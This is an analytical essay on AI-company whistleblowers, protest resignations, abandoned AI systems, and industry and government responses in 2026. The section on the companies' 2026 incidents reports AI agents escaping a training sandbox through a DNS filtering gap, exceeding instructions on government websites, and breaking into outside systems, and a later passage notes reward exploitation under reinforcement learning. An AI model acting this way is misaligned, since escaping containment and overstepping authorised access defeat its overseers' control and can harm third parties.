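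A published policy lets outsiders look for weaknesses. Transformer pointed out that reports made under OpenAI's policy went through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint became a lawsuit. Figures on what happens to employees who make reports would be more informative, since even a well-written policy does little good if everyone who uses it leaves within a year.

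Anthropic openly supported SB 53, but The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they might expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent AIWI a legal demand to stop the campaign.

Many employees may not know their options. In an early AIWI survey, most insiders at frontier companies did not know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions probably know more about the subject than their colleagues, so awareness could be even lower among other staff.

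AIWI has since begun a larger anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results. It also runs a service that lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This could help people who are unsure whether their worry is serious.

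### Visas, careers and colleagues

For an employee on a work visa, losing a job can mean leaving the country and losing years of progress towards permanent residence. The federal bill would not change this. Gitau and colleagues want the government to let such employees stay and work for up to two years while it considers their complaint, since protection that came only after they had won would be too late.

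Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she raised and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but her former colleagues may have become more cautious about speaking out either way.

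One employee told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Someone who is given duller projects or no longer told about important meetings would struggle to prove retaliation in court.

People's careers vary a great deal after they leave or speak out. AIWI has published the stories of six technology workers who spoke out under their own names, though not all of them worked on AI. Three later founded organisations that try to hold the AI industry to account, and one still works for the company they criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but could not find work. AIWI chose these six from more than 70 cases, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

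People who leave also lose access to the newest models and to the colleagues who understand them. Safety researchers therefore lose the best way to find out whether the fear that made them leave was correct. Joining an outside evaluator, as Joe Benton did, only partly solves this. Evaluators often depend on access that a company can withdraw, and Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill may not protect evaluators from the company whose models they test. An evaluator whose results embarrass the company may therefore have to consider whether publishing them would lead the company to block its next test.

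### Silence and sacrifice as evidence

Losses like these make a resignation more credible but make silence harder to interpret. Suppose half of a company's staff are seriously afraid of a catastrophe. If 5% of them and 0.5% of everyone else would resign in protest at great personal sacrifice, about 91% of those who resigned would be afraid. If half of the frightened staff and a quarter of the others would sign a letter that required no sacrifice, only 67% of the signers would be afraid.

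With the same invented figures, 49% of those who did not resign would still be afraid, almost the same share as in the whole company. A low number of protest resignations is therefore weak evidence that a company's staff are calm. The silence of former OpenAI employees before May 2024 was even weaker evidence because of the exit agreements.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is probably stronger evidence of sincerity than Coxon's lost shares, since Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth solely to keep the right to speak. But a sacrifice can't show that a forecast is correct, and its size in dollars may be misleading. A $150,000 loss could be serious for a new employee but trivial for someone who had sold millions of dollars of shares the year before.

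The people who speak publicly are therefore likely to be those with the least to lose, such as citizens, people with savings and people near the end of their careers. A young researcher on a visa with a family to support risks more. If the two groups worry about different things, the public record will give too much weight to the worries of the more secure group. It may also make those worries seem to have begun later than they did, because people have reason to stay quiet until their shares vest or they have a chance to sell them.

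Speaking anonymously is less risky than speaking publicly, and may encourage some people who would otherwise stay silent. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously took concerns about AI to journalists. Readers can't judge what an anonymous source has risked, but they can sometimes check a document the source provides. One of these cases involved a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and its value as evidence did not depend on who leaked it.

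Anonymity offers only partial protection, however. In another of the 16 cases, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and internal messages. The team used it to compare news articles with internal communications and identify which employees had seen the leaked information.

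## What withdrawal and opposition have changed

People who give up a job or shares over AI usually hope to change what developers build. It is hard to tell whether they succeed, because organisations drop projects and delay models for many reasons and seldom publish those reasons. Researchers have studied this question most closely for single systems, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. For whole companies and governments, most of the evidence consists of changes that came soon after a protest.

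### Why organisations drop a system

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) asked why organisations decide against building an AI system or abandon one they have begun to build or use. They reviewed about 160 sources, including academic papers, industry reports and journalism, and sorted the reasons into six groups. They then looked for the same reasons in two sets of real cases.

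One set came from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of harms and controversies involving AI and other algorithms. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries. Chappidi and Singh searched the entries for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the organisation's response and found 143 matches. They removed 52 of these, mostly because the entry did not concern an AI system, or because the organisation had only changed the system or later brought it back. The remaining 91 cases date from 2016 to 2025.

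The other set came from a survey of 28 people who design, build or manage AI systems. They described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, 5 that went ahead against the respondent's judgement, and 23 projects that they considered justified.

| Reason | Examples | Incident cases out of 91, in the paper's text | Incident cases out of 91, in its table | Survey cases out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
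| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, employees or campaigners | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection law, liability | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | Unsuitable data, poor performance | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Resource constraints | Too little money, time or expertise | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | New priorities, no backing from senior managers | 3 | 10 | 9 |

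A case can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases. The paper's text and table differ on four of the six groups. For development problems, the table's 23 is also the number of cases in which the text mentions poor performance, so the table may leave out the other three. The appendix classifies one surveyed project differently from the main tables, which would raise the survey's count of development problems from 14 to 15. None of these differences affects the main contrast, which is that ethical concerns contributed to 89% of the incident cases and 18% of the survey cases.

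Most of that contrast comes from how each source collects its cases. The repository relies on public reports of harm, and 77 of its 91 systems were already in use when their owners dropped them. A project that fails before deployment harms nobody and gets no press coverage. Suppose organisations drop 1,000 AI systems, 50 of them over ethical concerns. If the press reports 60% of those 50 and 1% of the rest, a database of press reports will contain about 40 cases, three-quarters of them involving ethics.

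The survey has the opposite bias. Respondents reported abandonment at deployment for only one of the 12 dropped systems, so most of these projects had little chance to cause a scandal. Some people may also prefer to say that a project ran out of time rather than that it was unethical. Chappidi and Singh recruited respondents through professional networks, and 17 cases are too few to estimate how common any reason is. The figure of 3 in 17 also combines the 12 systems that organisations dropped with 5 that continued, and all three systems with ethical concerns were among those dropped.

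The study counts employees as stakeholders but contains little about those who refuse or resign. The feedback that Chappidi and Singh describe in the incident cases came mainly from users, campaigners, experts and journalists. One survey respondent warned a client that a tool for reading leases might produce false information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the project went ahead.

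The survey suggests that someone who wants to stop a project may have more success arguing that it won't work or will cost too much than arguing that it is wrong. Chappidi and Singh recommend making organisations spell out such costs early, partly because this could discourage projects that are also ethically risky. Parnas made this kind of argument against missile-defence software. Such arguments are much less useful against frontier models, which mostly work and bring in a lot of money.

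### Campaigns against a system, and what happens afterwards

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to get rid of harmful systems, 24 of which had led to abandonment by the time they wrote. Typically, people discovered that a system existed or was doing harm, gathered evidence and publicised it, then argued with the owner until somebody decided whether to repair the system, drop it or leave it alone. A system's past decisions usually stood even after it was abandoned.

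Publicity often led owners to abandon a system. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a program to predict child maltreatment, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press investigation. A US senator had contacted the department right after the story. Most owners who abandoned a system did so voluntarily, since going to court took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement for people whose home care an algorithm had cut.

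Johnson and colleagues picked cases that had enough public documentation and covered different fields, and they counted a system as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it, so the 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. They also worked from public sources, and suspect that some owners had unstated financial reasons for abandoning a system.

Systems that organisations abandon often come back. The police software company PredPol lost its contracts with some cities but kept dozens of others. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product, it changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 another company, SoundThinking, bought some of its technology and kept versions of the software going. Chappidi and Singh found the same pattern. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but resumed in Pittsburgh, and many of the people Chappidi and Singh surveyed expected their organisations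 to try again with more time or staff. Google's drone work for Project Maven also went to other companies.

Campaigners against frontier AI face harder conditions than most of those in the study. Johnson and colleagues found that owners gave up stand-alone products, such as a single chatbot, much more easily than systems on which other processes depended, and thousands of businesses now depend on each of the leading general models. The laws they found banned using a technology but never developing it, which would not help someone who fears the building of superintelligence. Johnson and colleagues also warn that their account may not fit recent general-purpose systems at all.

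### What the companies did after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI stopped developing its newest models twice in three months. It first stopped in July, after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI stopped again on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to have to pause again.

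OpenAI halted training in September because an AI agent had escaped a closed training environment five days earlier, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). While looking up information, the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more measures against such behaviour. ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

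Condon also links the halt to a disclosure OpenAI made a few hours before announcing it. The company said that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, an agent found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Both events may have influenced the decision, and both involved faults in OpenAI's own systems.

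Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze part of its training set-up and paused training it considered non-essential. 北京商报 describes these as corrective measures after Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic also delayed its next large training run by six weeks.

The campaigners may not deserve credit for all this, even though the employees' statement, Coxon's resignation and the demands for a slowdown came in the same few months. A company whose model has just escaped has a good reason to stop training even without protests. OpenAI also set its own condition for resuming, which did not match what any of the campaigns had asked for. The case for the campaigners' influence would be much stronger if OpenAI had stopped without an incident or waited for outside approval before resuming.

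The protests could still have made the pauses more likely or more public. Condon notes that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. A company under that pressure may lose less by pausing, because its critics will approve and its competitors face the same pressure. There is no evidence of how much this mattered inside OpenAI.

The employees' influence is easiest to see in the words companies use. Two months after employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI titled its September announcement "Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities", but adopting the word commits a company to very little. Campaigners and management also overlap, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the employees' statement.

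### The proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits to their models' ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He wanted to measure ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. If it gives the correct piece a probability *p*, its loss on that prediction is −ln *p*. The average loss over a long text is *L*, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better have generally also been better at other tasks.

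Companies could therefore agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. They would have to test every model on the same text, because some texts are much easier to predict than others.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, from GPT-3.5 up to an unreleased model from November. He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared standards was more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage and called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

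On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though it also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal goes further than *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI had endorsed earlier and which only asked for tools that somebody might use later, but they gave no figure for the first limit.

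Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with an essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he had serious doubts about using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.

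The last objection is the most important for safety. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could build a dangerous model while staying within the limit. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit whatever the reward measures, and many accounts of loss of control begin with this behavior. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the kind of training that most worries safety researchers.

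One alternative is to limit computation, as Scher and colleagues propose, but this has become harder to do well. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. A government that based its limit on outsiders' estimates might have set it too high to restrict anyone.

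Coxon had some influence on these proposals. Four days after his resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing and then said he mostly agreed with Coxon. When Pachocki argued for shared standards in November, he linked to one of Amodei's essays. But in June, before Coxon had said anything in public, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. Coxon may have made the companies' leaders act sooner or speak more plainly, but he probably did not give them the idea.

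The proposals had not slowed anything down by early December. Anthropic's models kept improving in the months when Amodei called for a slowdown. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

The disclosures are a more definite change. AI companies had treated these figures as some of their most sensitive secrets, but two leading companies published them within a fortnight. Outsiders can now see roughly how fast each company's models are improving, and any agreement on pace would require that information.

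### What governments did

Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders floated a ban on superintelligence on 3 September. Coxon resigned five days later, so the resignation cannot have prompted the proposal. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September.

The bill would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had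 struggled to agree on much milder rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were still developing more capable models in November, so the pause had not taken effect.

AI researchers contributed to Sanders's bill to ban AI "superintelligence" mainly by supporting it. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Endorsements like these make it harder to dismiss a bill as the work of politicians who don't understand the technology, but they could not give this one a majority. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the heads of technology companies were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders unveiled the bill.

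In July, company employees asked the US government to help build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The closest the government came that September was an agreement between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. This could help with the technical side of the request, since the two governments can hardly control the pace of development without sharing what they know.

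But Trump rejected the purpose of the request almost immediately. He told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. Condon reports that Trump considered fears about AI overblown. By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, but their support and the protests from below had not persuaded him.

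### Whether departures backfire

Some critics argue that departures make AI more dangerous by leaving companies with fewer cautious people. They usually cite OpenAI, where, by Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

These losses left OpenAI with fewer safety researchers, but nobody knows what the missing ones would have prevented. Leike resigned partly because he could not get the computing power his team needed, so he may already have had little influence. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, long after many of its internal critics had gone. The remaining safety staff may still have been able to influence decisions, or the incidents may have become too serious for any management to ignore.

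The industry doesn't lose a cautious researcher who joins another developer. Leike and Schulman, for example, both left OpenAI for Anthropic. Whether their moves made the world safer depends on which company was more likely to build something dangerous, and on whether each of them had more influence in the new job. The claim that the industry loses cautious researchers is more convincing for people who give up safety research altogether, since no other developer gains their work.

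Critics also argue that people who leave create new competitors. They have better evidence for this, though most of it comes from the founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI staff. Michael Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year, compared with about $70 billion for OpenAI, and that the two companies' best models were level on one overall score. Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", meaning it might have to sell new shares at a lower price than before.

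The people who left OpenAI to build AI more safely created a rival that now brings in more revenue than OpenAI. This probably sped up AI progress, as Amodei and Coxon have both suggested.

How much faster AI advanced as a result is much less clear. If the founders had stayed, they would have spent those years improving OpenAI's models, and Google would still have been competing. Anthropic has also had some effects in the other direction. Its rivals copied its policy on managing dangerous models, and Pachocki's proposal would have had little point without another leading company willing to answer it.

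This objection applies only to people who start or join a rival developer. Benton joined an outside evaluator, Adler turned to writing about policy, and Hinton turned to public speaking, so none of them added a competitor to the race by leaving.

### Whether departures inform the public

The benefits of speaking out are often easier to trace. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped make its terms public in May 2024, and within days the company promised not to enforce them. This is probably the clearest case of a departure changing a company's behaviour, because OpenAI did what its critics wanted and had no other apparent reason to act that week. But the change concerned former employees' right to speak and had no direct effect on how OpenAI built its models.

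Leike's resignation that month also got a response. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes OpenAI publicly defending its approach. Reassurances are easy to give, though, and OpenAI still dissolved Leike's team.

Former staff had more success when they took their case to officials who could act on it. In 2025 OpenAI planned to remove its business from the control of its founding non-profit. Former employees joined academics and campaigners in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and that this purpose takes priority over any wish to build it. In support, it quotes Altman, who said in 2017 that the founders did not "ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

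In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. This can't be credited to the former employees alone, because charities had also objected and Elon Musk was suing the company over the plan. But unlike most other critics, the former employees could describe from experience what OpenAI had told its staff about its mission.

Much of what the public learned in 2026 came from people who had not resigned. The companies themselves disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. An outside evaluator with enough access may therefore be able to inform the public without anyone resigning.

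Coxon's resignation reached a far larger audience than any of these disclosures was likely to reach alone, but he revealed no wrongdoing, and officials had already heard his warning. In 2025 the two attorneys general already had the legal power to block OpenAI's plan but needed reasons to use it. By September 2026 Trump had heard the warnings from employees, former employees and chief executives, and disagreed with them.
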